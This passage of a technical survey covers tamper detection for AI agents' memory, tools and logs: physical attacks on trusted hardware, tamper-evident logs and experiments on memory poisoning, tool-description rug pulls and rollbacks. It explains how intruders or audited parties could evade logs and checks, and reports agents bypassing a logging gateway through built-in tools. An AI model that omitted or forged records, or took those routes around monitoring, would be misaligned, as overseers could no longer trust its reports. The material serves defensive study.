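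Attestation helps less with shared inputs, because a protected checker still gets its files through the ordinary operating system, which can give the checker a different copy from the one it gives the harness. Preventing this requires moving the harness and the model into the protected environment too, but that much additional software gives an intruder more places to look for a flaw.

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on these environments: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. According to Sakurai, Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same protected memory address to the same ciphertext, so repetitions reveal information. SecurityWeek reported that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, an older type of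 memory. TEE.fail works with DDR5, so it affects the latest Intel and AMD products.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their device for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose attestation status was fully up to date, and could then sign reports for unprotected programs. They also ran AI workloads, including the front end of a language model, without protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation for its graphics processors. In such cases, the remote party receives a valid signature and the description it expects. This is the shared-key problem again, because anyone who has the key can sign a report about any state.

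Intel and AMD both regard such physical attacks as out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't correct the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". According to Chuang and colleagues, the disagreement arises because the manufacturers assume that a data centre guards the machine, while many customers use the technology so that they don't have to trust whoever runs it. A company that runs its agent on its own guarded servers therefore loses fairly little, but one that rents a server from a stranger and relies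 on attestation to keep the stranger honest loses most of the protection it wanted.

Attestation proves what code is running but not where, so Sakurai adds a check of the machine's identity. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier, and the remote party checks that it matches the identifier in the attestation report. An attacker's own machine has a different identifier, and stealing that machine's key doesn't help because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the machine. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. However, the remote party now has to trust the organisation's locks and staff, and Sakurai leaves attackers who can reach the organisation's machines out of scope.

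Intel offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. In a third approach, the Proof of Cloud registry, several independent organisations jointly record where each processor is. Sakurai criticises the amount of work this takes, since members may have to inspect machines in person and must vote on each addition. However, the extra work prevents a dishonest member from adding a machine alone.

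Physical security isn't always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the root secret behind attestation. A certificate of location would presumably not reveal the attack, since the machine is still at the certified location.

### A reference on another host

Sending the root digest to another computer after each run uses far fewer resources, and a small server can hold years of digests. Most of the difficulty is in setting the permissions. If the agent's machine can overwrite old digests on the server, so can an intruder on the agent's machine. The server should timestamp each new digest with its own clock and refuse to replace old ones. It should also raise an alarm when an expected digest doesn't arrive, because an intruder may be able to block the message.

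A second computer is only partly separate if the same administrator password opens both machines or if both belong to one cloud account. If the agent's machine fetches r and compares it locally, the intruder can't change r but can replace the comparison program. If the other host does the comparison but asks the agent's machine for the file, the intruder can send the evening's copy. It is better for the other host to read the disk directly, for example through the storage system, although the harness might still load something other than what that host read.

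### Separate devices on the network

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, has published a more ambitious design in Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya considers two rival states that have agreed on rules for AI and want to check each other's data centres, but neither trusts the other's chips. Cankaya notes that sabotage during a chip's manufacture can be nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope.

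The design separates recording from judging. Network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving groups of AI servers, hash it, and send only the hashes to the inspecting side, so confidential data stays in the building. The taps have fixed functions and no reprogrammable software. The data centre's operator keeps the original traffic, or a means of reproducing it, and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the taps send nothing else. Both sides store the hashes.

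Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated room inside the data centre. If the data is missing or doesn't match, the operator fails the check. The room contains at least three sets of computers from different supply chains, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each set rebuilds the messages and repeats the model's computation. A small trusted device can delegate the heavy computation to an untrusted processor. It gives the processor the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed answer, so the processor can't simply copy it. No result leaves the room until all the sets agree.

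In the overnight example, a tap between the company's harness and a hosted model would hash the morning's prompt, including the nine-day rule. Someone could later edit the company's transcript, but not the hash the inspectors already hold. The tap wouldn't record the overnight edit itself, because the intruder made it on the company's disk.

Cankaya also proposes optional probes that check what a machine holds in memory. A probe requests randomly chosen pieces of data and times the reply. Reading local memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a machine that keeps its clean copy elsewhere would reply too slowly. This would address part of the shared-input problem, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell two servers' memory apart by timing.

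Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has yet built it in full. The system also needs guards, cameras and inspections, because a device that someone has physically altered can't be relied on to report the tampering. The operator might bypass the taps by sending information by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya also says that the comparison in the isolated room "hinges on the different devices not having the same vulnerabilities".

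### Who checks the outside checker

An outside checker is also a computer with software and a disk, so it seems to need a checker of its own, which would need another, and so on. Thompson's argument makes this worse, since every new machine has its own compiler and processor.

The regress rules out a checker that can't fail, but detecting changes requires only two independent records, meaning that no single party can write both. Suppose the company's server keeps one digest of the evening's memory and an auditor's server keeps another. Either server may have flaws, but to get the altered memory passed, the intruder has to change both digests to the same new value before morning. Changing only one produces a mismatch that someone will investigate. The company doesn't have to prove beforehand that the auditor's server is sound, because each comparison tests the two servers against each other.

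Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of corrupting each of three witnesses. If the witnesses are independent, the chance of corrupting all three is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. If one host runs all three, a single break-in corrupts them together, so the chance is still 5%, which is 400 times as high.

Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these. Suppose an administrator's password works on all three hosts and has a 1% chance of leaking, and separate weaknesses account for the rest of each host's 5% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is then about 0.0101, roughly 80 times what it would be if the hosts failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from the password. Giving one of the three hosts a different administrator would greatly reduce that chance, but adding a fourth host with the same password would hardly change it.

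If a pass requires all three witnesses to agree, any corrupted witness can cause a false alarm, and the chance that at least one is corrupted is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With a majority vote, a single corrupted witness would not change the result, but an intruder would need only two of the three, and the chance that at least two are corrupted is 0.725%. Cankaya's design requires full agreement, despite the false alarms. One side could exploit this by causing faults on purpose, since each fault blocks a result and can leak one bit of information. A cheating operator could also blame a real mismatch on a broken device. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate and how they will investigate a mismatch.

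## How tamper-evident logs compare with checks of the state

A check of the state compares the state at two moments. Even if several independent witnesses confirm the morning's result, the owner doesn't learn when the 90 became a 9, or whether something else changed during the night and changed back. A tamper-evident log records the events in between, and is built so that a reader can detect whether entries were later edited, deleted or reordered. The main techniques are older than AI agents, and agent logs now use them with few changes.

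### Linked time-stamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a way to certify when someone created or last changed a digital file. If a service only signed each file's digest and the date, it could sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta therefore linked the certificates. The client sends the service only a digest, so the file stays private. The service returns a certificate that contains a serial number, the time, the digest and a hash of the previous certificate's details, and later tells the client who received the next certificate. To back-date a file, the service would have to insert a new certificate between two that other clients already hold, and the hashes would no longer match. Haber and Stornetta concluded that neither back-dating nor forward-dating is feasible, even if the client and the service cooperate.

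Someone who doubts a certificate follows the links until they reach one they already trust. The method therefore needs some trustworthy digests that anyone can look up, as *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* acknowledges. The company Surety has used the idea since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber with the chain's current hash printed in the New York Times. A forger would have to alter every copy of the newspaper to replace that hash.

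An agent's log can use the same links, with one entry for each tool call or memory write. If nobody outside holds a copy of the latest digest, the links give little protection against an intruder who can write to the log. An intruder who edits entry 400 of 1,000 can recompute the last 601 digests in a fraction of a second. Cutting entries off the end is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening the work of AI agents that design genomes, notes that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A log cut to 650 entries therefore looks the same as one that never had more. To detect the cut, the verifier needs the latest digest and the number of entries from a source the intruder can't change.

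### Keys that change after every entry

*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) gives a short proof that keyed digests, or tags, protect a log's entries from an intruder who doesn't have the key. Each tag covers the entry's number, its content and the previous tag. At the first entry that differs from the original log, the intruder needs a valid tag for an input that the key's holder never tagged. Without the key, they can produce one only by breaking the tagging function. The proof starts from an altered entry, so it doesn't cover a log that has only lost its final entries.

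*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) tested a keyed chain that records people's decisions on whether a halted agent may resume. The test used ten-entry logs and five kinds of tampering: changing a field, deleting a middle entry, swapping the first two entries, replacing a tag with random digits, and forging the first entry's tag and copying the forgery into the second entry. The verifier detected all 500 alterations, 100 of each kind. This result already follows from the proof, because the simulated attacker didn't have the key, so the test mainly shows that the program works as designed. The test didn't include removing entries from the end of the log.

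In practice, an intruder who takes over the machine usually gets the key too. Schneier and Kelsey addressed this in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). In its simplest form, the method changes the key after every entry:

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ).

The machine starts with a key, K₁, and gives a copy to an auditor elsewhere. It tags entry i with Kᵢ, hashes Kᵢ to get Kᵢ₊₁, and erases Kᵢ. Anyone who has a key can compute all the later ones, but computing an earlier one would require inverting the hash function.

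Suppose a log eventually has 1,000 entries, and an intruder takes over the machine just after it has finished entry 700. The only key left on the machine is K₇₀₁. To change entry 613 undetected, the intruder would need K₆₁₃, which is no longer there. The first 700 entries are therefore safe from undetected editing, reordering and insertion, whereas with one fixed key the intruder could have rewritten the whole log. The intruder can still use K₇₀₁ to compute the later keys and give any false entry from 701 onwards a valid tag. When the auditor recomputes the keys from K₁, all 1,000 tags pass. The entries made before the takeover may show how the intruder got in, but the tags don't show where those entries end.

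The intruder can still cut the log short. If the machine keeps a separate tag for each entry, a log that ends at entry 650 will still pass the check. The intruder can't add a false entry 651 because K₆₅₁ has been erased, so an auditor who expects more entries will notice that the log stops there. The machine can make the cut easier to notice by regularly sending the auditor its current entry count. It can also keep a single running tag, combining each new tag with the old one and then erasing the old one. The intruder then has no valid tag for a log of 650 entries. Both the changing key and the running tag depend on proper erasure. A forgotten backup of the machine from the time of entry 600 would let the intruder rewrite the log from there.

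### Proving that a log has only grown

With a plain chain, an auditor who saw the log at 700 entries and returns at 1,000 has to process all 300 new entries to confirm that the first 700 are unchanged. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) replaced the chain with a history tree, a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, a system that produces sealed records of agents' runs, the length of the history tree's proofs grows only with the logarithm of the log's length. One kind of proof shows that an entry is in the log. Another, the consistency proof, shows that a later log begins with all the entries of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

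The consistency proof for the two logs in this example consists of nine digests, which take up 288 bytes. The tree divides the first 700 entries into blocks of 512, 128, 32, 16, 8 and 4. The log's operator sends the digest of each block, plus three more digests for entries 701–704, 705–768 and 769–1,000. The auditor combines the first six digests, which should give the old root, and then all nine, which should give the new one. If the operator has changed entry 613, the block that contains it has a new digest, and no set of nine digests can produce both roots.

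Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Käsper described in 2013, applies such trees to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The logs are public and append-only, and each log's operator regularly signs the current root. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates issued for the site without permission.

A dishonest operator can still show different logs to different readers. Suppose entry 613 records the deletion of the backups. The operator keeps two versions that are identical up to entry 612, then shows the engineers the version with the deletion and the auditor the one without it. Each version only grows, so every consistency proof succeeds for both the engineers and the auditor. They can detect the deception by comparing signed roots for the same number of entries. If the roots differ, the operator's signatures on both are evidence against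 the operator.

Someone has to arrange this comparison. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, the designers of Certificate Transparency called for readers to exchange signed roots but left the method to later work. Syta and colleagues then proposed that a group of independent witnesses jointly sign each root before anyone accepts it, and NovaFabric uses this approach. An honest witness who has signed a root for a log of 1,000 entries will refuse to sign a different root for a log of that length. The signatures add no protection if the operator runs all the witnesses.

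Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested the layers separately on a log of 10,000 artificial events, tampering at ten positions. A plain chain caught every reordering, but it caught edits and deletions at only nine of the ten positions, missing those at the last entry because no later entry contained its digest. Adding a Merkle tree for every 100 events caught these too, apparently because the test altered the events but not the stored tree. An intruder who controlled the machine could presumably rebuild the tree as well. Neither the chain nor the tree detected a second version of the log. Comparing the log with roots published on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, exposed the second version at all ten positions.

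### The two methods side by side

| | Check of the state | Tamper-evident log |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner stores | One digest or a tree of digests for each snapshot | An entry for every event, with a digest or tag |
| What a change looks like | The present bytes no longer match the reference | A recorded change is an ordinary entry; an edit to the record breaks a link |
| Order and time | The change happened between two checks | The order of entries is fixed; times depend on a clock or an anchor |
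| Restoring the old state | Needs a separate copy | Possible if the entries contain the full text of each write |
| Cost | Grows with the size of the state at each check | Grows with the number of events |
| Privacy | A digest reveals little | Entries may contain prompts, customer data and passwords |

Each method detects changes that the other misses. The overnight edit bypasses the harness, so it leaves no log entry and every link in the log remains valid. Only the state check detects it. An in-band change, such as a harmful instruction that the agent saved from a web page, passes the state check, but the log has an entry for the write and perhaps an earlier entry for the page.

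Brömme (2026) points out in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that an anchored digest shows only that a record existed by the time of anchoring, so the event may have happened much earlier. If several agents send digests to a blockchain at once, the order in which they appear may depend on fees and network delays. Brömme therefore wants a separate component to number the events before anyone anchors them. This gives the order in which the component received the events, but it doesn't show that one caused another.

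A log adds little processing time and storage for most agents. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, full protection took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and increased storage from 272 to 512 bytes per event. They estimated that anchoring 100,000 events, with one root for every 100, would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite events before the next root made them permanent. Anchoring roots more often shortens this window but costs more.

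Which method is better also depends on which part of the state is being checked. Nothing normally writes to a model's weights after their release, so a log of writes would be almost empty, and a digest of the file is simpler. An agent's memory may legitimately change many times a day, so a digest taken last week is of little use without a record of the approved changes since.

Privacy is a bigger problem for logs than for checks of the state because logs collect what passes through the agent, including things it never saves to memory. Deleting an entry to protect someone's data would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead and logs every decision. When a record becomes too old, the gateway erases its encrypted contents but keeps the row. The chain still verifies because it covers a digest of the contents instead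 of the encrypted text. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

The remaining digests can still reveal what an erased entry said. Anyone who suspects that it said "9 days" can hash that text and compare the result with the digest. Mixing a secret random value into each entry before hashing prevents anyone from confirming a guess this way, provided the owner erases that value along with the contents.

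### Replaying the log to predict the state

An owner who has both a snapshot and a log can combine them. Let s₀ be a trusted snapshot and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ the writes recorded since then. The checker applies them in order to get the expected state,

s* = wₙ(… w₂(w₁(s₀)) …),

and compares H(s*) with the digest of the state it finds.

Suppose Monday's snapshot contains a 60-day rule for backups. The log then records three writes: the agent adds a customer's address, the owner changes 60 days to 90, and the agent removes a finished task. Replaying these writes on the snapshot produces a memory file with 90 days. If the file on disk has 9 days instead, someone or something changed it without using the ordinary way of writing. The owner can restore the correct text from the replay. Replaying the log also detects a rollback, because it produces June's memory while the disk contains March's.

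If the harmful write is in the log, the expected and actual states match, so the comparison passes. But the owner can find the entry and see when the agent made the write. They can also replay the log without that entry, though later writes may have relied on it and would need a separate review.

This only works if the log contains every legitimate write. If an owner corrects the memory file in a text editor, the check will raise an alarm. NovaFabric has a small example of this problem. Seyedkazemi Ardebili wants its databases to be fully rebuildable from the sealed records of runs, but those records omit one relation, which links a run to the run that started it and reaches the database by another route. A checker that compared the rebuilt database with the real one would report a difference every time, even without tampering. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls this a defect in the design.

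The log should also contain the exact text of each write, so that the checker can replay the writes without the model or the tools. If it contained only the request that led to the write, the checker would have to run the agent again, and the model might write something else. Storing the model's answers isn't enough to repeat a run either. When NovaFabric repeated runs with stored model answers, only two of ten workloads that used tools completed, because it didn't store the tools' responses for reuse.

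An intruder can defeat the combined check by altering the memory and adding a matching log entry with a valid tag. If the keys change over time, the intruder can forge entries only from the moment of the break-in onward, but that is enough to hide an edit made at that moment. Like any check of the state, the comparison also misses a change that someone undid before the check ran.

### Why an unaltered log may be incomplete

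*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses an invented teaching example in which a firm says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and every entry verifies. It lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the firm's mail gateway, which other staff run, has a record of four from the agent's account. The signatures don't show whether the agent sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log lost an entry, or a person used the account.

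Zhao and colleagues turn this into a proof. They assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out actions but never records one it didn't take. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter or forge these records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval. A "world" is one possible history of the period, together with its records.

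An auditor's rule takes some of these records as input and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. If the rule gets the same records in two possible worlds, it must return the same verdict in both. If the claim is true in one of those worlds and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable", because either of the other verdicts would be wrong in one of them.

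An auditor who has only the agent's own log can't confirm that the agent sent no unapproved emails. For any history in which that claim is true, there is another in which the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both, so a sound rule, meaning one that never supports a false claim, can never return "supported". The same applies to approvals. If a person's approval of a particular recipient and attachment was recorded only in the agent's chat window, the auditor's records would be the same if nobody had approved them. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the log's digests don't help, because an event that never entered the log changes none of them.

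*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, appears to claim the opposite when it says that Merkle proofs let auditors confirm that a log is complete. The disagreement is largely about what "complete" means. A consistency proof shows that nobody removed an entry between two published roots, and consecutive numbers reveal a gap if an event received a number and then disappeared. Neither reveals an event that nobody submitted to the log. Kamimura wants auditors to be able to tell a quiet period from one whose entries someone deleted. The proofs make this possible for entries covered by an earlier root, but auditors still couldn't tell an agent that stopped logging for an hour from one that did nothing.

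The proof by Zhao and colleagues is convincing, but it concerns certainty. A sound rule must never be wrong in any possible world, however unlikely. Professional auditors accept some risk of error, and Zhao and colleagues say they leave out sampling and the question of which errors are large enough to matter. An auditor with good evidence that a logging program loses only one event in a million might reasonably accept its log. That evidence would have to come from outside the log, though, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues recommend. They haven't tested their method, but they cite an experiment in which a hash chain kept by the harness itself flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications.

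Their assumptions also make it easier to refute a claim than to support one. If the gateway and the agent's own log show an email, and a complete list of approvals contains none for it, then the claim that every email was approved is false, even if many other records are missing. This assumes that the audited party never invents an action. If it could, an action that appears only in its own log might never have happened, so it couldn't refute a claim. Dropping the assumption wouldn't make it any easier to support a claim, because it only adds possible worlds.

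By the same reasoning, a check of the state cannot distinguish a file that someone altered and then restored from one that nobody touched.

### What recent agent logs leave out

The designers of agent logs mostly acknowledge this limit. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder protects the events it receives, but it doesn't guarantee that it receives them all. Its chain of roots reveals a missing batch of events, but not an event left out of a batch. They suggest running the tool gateway in a trusted execution environment, so that an outsider could confirm that the operator hadn't modified it. That would make it harder to switch off recording, but the gateway would be exposed to the hardware weaknesses of such environments.

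In Kodathala's tests with two agent programs, the agents' built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web stayed on alongside the gateway. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway, so the gateway's log would have an intact chain but no record of the action. Kodathala recommends putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keeping passwords on the gateway so that other tools can't use them.

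NovaFabric is designed to drop or summarise events when its local buffer is full or its collector is unreachable, so that recording never delays the agent. In ten test scenarios, it recorded every model call and MCP tool call that it should have, but its overall completeness score was only 0.652 because it doesn't yet record some other kinds of event. Publishing such a score helps auditors see which kinds of event the log is likely to lack.

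The logs in Kodathala's gateway and *BioFirewall* also can't protect against rewriting by a privileged insider unless the operator anchors them outside the system, which may never happen. Kodathala says that someone with full control of the database could rewrite the entire chain, and that only an outside copy of the latest hash would reveal it. The gateway makes this hash available, but the operator has to publish it. *BioFirewall* supports outside anchoring but doesn't provide the outside store, and its current release leaves the log and the verifier under the same administrator.

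A signed record can also be false from the start. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign an invented account of a run, and that no later check will detect it. Brömme describes a compromised logging program that suppresses the real message and anchors a harmless substitute. An auditor who later compares hashes will find the substitute unaltered.

The usual remedy is a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the run. Zhao and colleagues want every deployment to name one for each important kind of action and to check each record against the other. If an email appears only in the gateway's record, that suggests the agent failed to log it. If it appears only in the agent's log, the agent may have invented it, or the message may never have left. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes another recent design, *Notarized Agents*, in which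 the services an agent calls sign receipts for the calls they receive. A second writer covers only the actions that reach it, so the owner still needs to check the files on the company's own disk.

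## Experiments on altered memory, instructions and tool descriptions

In 2026, several teams built checks for the files that agents keep between runs, and some deliberately altered those files to see what the checks would catch. Jin and colleagues, who designed ElephantAgent, ran the trials closest to the overnight example. Before every request, ElephantAgent compares an agent's memory, instructions and tool descriptions with a reference on other machines.

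### What ElephantAgent checks

ElephantAgent covers the part of the state that the agent relies on when it plans, which Jin and colleagues write as

C = ⟨T, M⟩.

T is the tool state (each tool's name, description, input format and permissions), and M is the memory (the instructions, the transcript and the agent's notes). Neither includes ordinary working files such as test logs, because other programs rewrite those files between requests.

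The property they want is contextual state continuity. Imagine an ideal copy of the agent on a machine that nobody can tamper with. It gets the same requests and approved updates as the real agent, and the same answers from the model and the tools. It starts from a state C₀ that the user approved and passes through C₁, C₂ and so on, with digests hₜ = H(Cₜ). The real agent has contextual state continuity if, whenever it starts planning after t completed requests, the state it receives matches the pair

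(t, hₜ).

The system may also refuse to continue. This definition rules out edits, which produce a digest the ideal copy never had, and rollbacks, which produce a digest from an earlier position.

Two programs enforce the property. A guard runs alongside the agent in a trusted execution environment. A ledger runs in several copies on other protected machines and keeps a numbered list of digests that it can only extend. When a request arrives, the guard hashes the current tool descriptions and memory and sends the ledger a fresh random number. The ledger signs that number together with its latest entry, so an intruder can't replay an old reply. If the entry matches the hash, the guard gives the agent exactly the content it hashed. If the entry doesn't match, or no reply arrives, the guard stops the request before the model receives anything.

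After the agent finishes, the guard works out the next state without writing it to disk and sends the state's digest to the ledger. The ledger accepts the digest only if the digest's number is exactly one higher than the last. The guard writes the new state to disk once it has a signed receipt. It also saves a protected note of the pending change beforehand, so that after a crash it can compare the note with the ledger and complete or discard the change.

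Approved updates need an extra step. Suppose the owner changes the backup rule from 90 days to 60 in a text editor. The memory on disk now contains 60, but the ledger's latest digest is for the memory with 90. The owner approves the exact change, and the guard confirms that the disk contains 60. It then puts 90 back in its own working copy, hashes that copy and compares the digest with the ledger's. If they match, nothing else has changed. The next request then records the updated memory's digest in the ledger. An intruder can't reuse the approval after a later update, because putting 90 back would no longer reproduce the latest digest.

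### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Jin and colleagues prove that this procedure gives contextual state continuity under five assumptions. The first two are that nobody can forge the ledger's signatures and that nobody can find two states with the same digest. The third is that the ledger only grows, one entry at a time. They rely on Nimble, an existing ledger program, for this property and don't prove it again. The fourth is that the guard runs as written and the agent can't bypass it. The fifth is that the guard and the ledger can authenticate each other and nobody can alter their messages. Jin and colleagues also assume that the user is honest and that the attacker doesn't control the model.

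Whether the assumption about authentication holds depends on the hardware. The test machines used Intel's protected environments, so someone who obtained an attestation key through TEE.fail could probably pass off a false ledger as the real one.

Making the guard hard to bypass also took considerable work. Jin and colleagues built ElephantAgent into DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek's software for running agents, and read its source code to find every route by which content reaches the model. They found that a tool's definition could change after the guard inspected it and before the harness used it. In four tests, the harness used the changed definition every time. After they added another check just before use, it never did. A different harness would have different routes, and missing one could break the guarantee.

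### The trials

Jin and colleagues ran each of two attacks ten times on ElephantAgent, the unprotected harness and five other defences. Every system used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the rug pull, a code-review service was approved and then rewrote its tool description to obtain the user's internal notes. In the rollback, the attacker restored the old memory file, in which the outside vendor was still approved, and the user then asked the agent to send a confidential patch to the currently authorised service. The table shows the number of trials in which the confidential text leaked.

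| System | What it relies on | Leaks in 10 rug pulls | Leaks in 10 rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | Signed memory entries with a record of their origins | 10 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Agreement between lines of reasoning drawn from memory | 10 | 7 |
| MCP tool pinning | Saved digests of approved tool descriptions | 0 | 10 |
| ACE | Checks on where a plan may send information | 0 | 10 |
| Tool Result Parsing | A model that extracts only the needed data from tool results | 8 | 10 |
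| Unprotected harness | The model's own caution | 5 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | A digest of the latest state on other machines | 0 | 0 |

Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage leaked in every rollback because it verifies entries individually, and each restored entry still had a valid signature. The signatures couldn't show that the owner had since withdrawn the approval.

Tool pinning blocks any tool whose description no longer matches its saved digest. It stopped every rug pull because the attacker could rewrite the description but not the digest. Pinning did not detect the rollback. The attacker restored the saved digests along with the other files, and the vendor's description had never changed anyway, so every comparison succeeded.

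Models caught the rollback slightly more often than signatures did, but not reliably. In three trials, A-MemGuard's model happened to classify the old policy as unsafe for the task and withheld the memory. The unprotected model avoided the leak in half of the rug pulls but leaked in every rollback, because the restored file contained only genuine text.

ElephantAgent stopped all 20 attacks before the model received a request. Jin and colleagues also ran 14 kinds of attack on ElephantAgent itself, ten times each, and all 140 attempts failed. These attacks included impersonating the ledger, crashing the guard halfway through an update, and editing memory files directly, which is the closest match to the deleted zero.

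### How much the trials prove

Ten trials give only a rough estimate for anything that depends on a model's judgement. If A-MemGuard leaked in seven out of ten, its long-run rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. Even with zero leaks in ten trials, the rate could be as high as 26%. That figure is too pessimistic for ElephantAgent because comparing digests gives the same result every time, so testing a variety of attacks matters more than repeating the same one.

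The same team chose the attacks, built the system that performed best and set up the defences it was compared with. MemLineage's official code wasn't available, so the team used a third party's version. ACE and Tool Result Parsing target malicious instructions from outside, and the rollback contained none. The results are convincing evidence that these defences don't protect against rollbacks, but weaker evidence of how well each defence does its intended job.

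ElephantAgent added little delay. Jin and colleagues gave the agent five coding tasks, ten times each, and the agent completed all 50 runs both with and without protection. After they removed random variation in the model's speed, protected runs took 1.02 to 1.07 times as long, an extra 0.6 to 1.0 seconds each. The current version hashes the whole protected state for every request, so the delay grows with the size of the state. In a separate test, a step took 45 milliseconds with 733 kilobytes of state and 97 milliseconds with 2,911 kilobytes, while the unprotected harness took about 22 milliseconds at both sizes. Hashing only the new part of the transcript would reduce the delay.

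These figures come from machines in a single data centre. The ledger's five copies were on only two machines, with three on one and two on the other. Losing the machine with three copies would have left the ledger without a majority and stopped the agent. An intruder could also stop the agent by altering a protected file. If a crash happens after an outside action, such as a payment, but before the ledger records the new state, the agent can repeat the action.

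### A test without an earlier state

Agent Memory Guard, a tool from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, takes a lighter approach. It stores SHA-256 digests of fixed entries as a baseline. According to Help Net Security, the developers tested it on 40 attacks and 15 harmless cases. It caught 92.5% of the attacks, including every attempt to alter a protected entry, and raised no false alarms. With only 15 harmless cases, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%. The median check took 59 microseconds.

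Each test began with a fresh guard that had no earlier state, so the tool could not use its check for entries that suddenly grow to ten times their previous size. That check would have caught one of the three missed attacks, so the tool might perform slightly better in use. The tests also left out the situation in the overnight example, where a baseline stays in storage for hours while an intruder has access to the machine. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, says that altering a fixed value always produces a mismatch. That is true if the baseline is intact, but the tests did not cover an intruder who can also replace or roll back the baseline. To cover that case, the developers would have to give the attacker write access to the baseline, then repeat the test with the baseline on another machine.

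### Authorising each write

Some designs record or require authorization for each change, so that a legitimate update doesn't look like an intrusion. Saidi's MutMem signs each change to a memory's retrieval score. In 20 measured changes, signing and storing took a median of 4.9 milliseconds and used 966 bytes per change. This overhead is low enough that an owner could sign every update to an agent's memory. An outside verifier needs trustworthy copies of the public keys to check the signatures.

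Because a false statement can carry a valid signature, MutMem also adds signed labels, such as "likely poison", to suspicious entries without deleting them. Saidi planted 500 misleading passages aimed at 100 questions. When the system ignored the labels, the top five search results included misleading passages for 94 questions, and the agent answered 40% correctly. When the system used the labels, no misleading passages appeared in the top five, and accuracy rose to 65%. The signatures only protect the labels from alteration, so this improvement came from the program that assigns the labels. That program looks for several passages from one session with the same unusual opening. An attacker could vary the openings, so the result may not carry over to other attacks.

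*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) requires confirmation before an agent can use stored text from outside. It treats as trusted only what the user typed and what someone has confirmed. A separate model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory and gives the main agent labels that stand for its findings, without the text. Suppose a web page says that backups need to be kept for only nine days. Before that value can reach the deletion tool, PerMIT displays it with its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model decides whether to allow it.

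Jiang and colleagues prove two properties and verify the proofs for a single user with Lean 4, a program that checks mathematics. One is that every value that reaches a sensitive tool either came directly from the user or has confirmation for that exact value and tool. The other compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that are alike except for their untrusted content. If DT is everything that PerMIT displayed, including the decisions, and Beh is everything the agent did, then

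DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) implies Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Hidden text therefore can't affect the agent unless it also changes something on the display. None of the attacks in Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that lie dormant in memory, succeeded in tests with automated confirmation. However, a confirmation doesn't cover the purpose or the date, so if a user confirms an account number for one payment, the agent can use it again for a different one.

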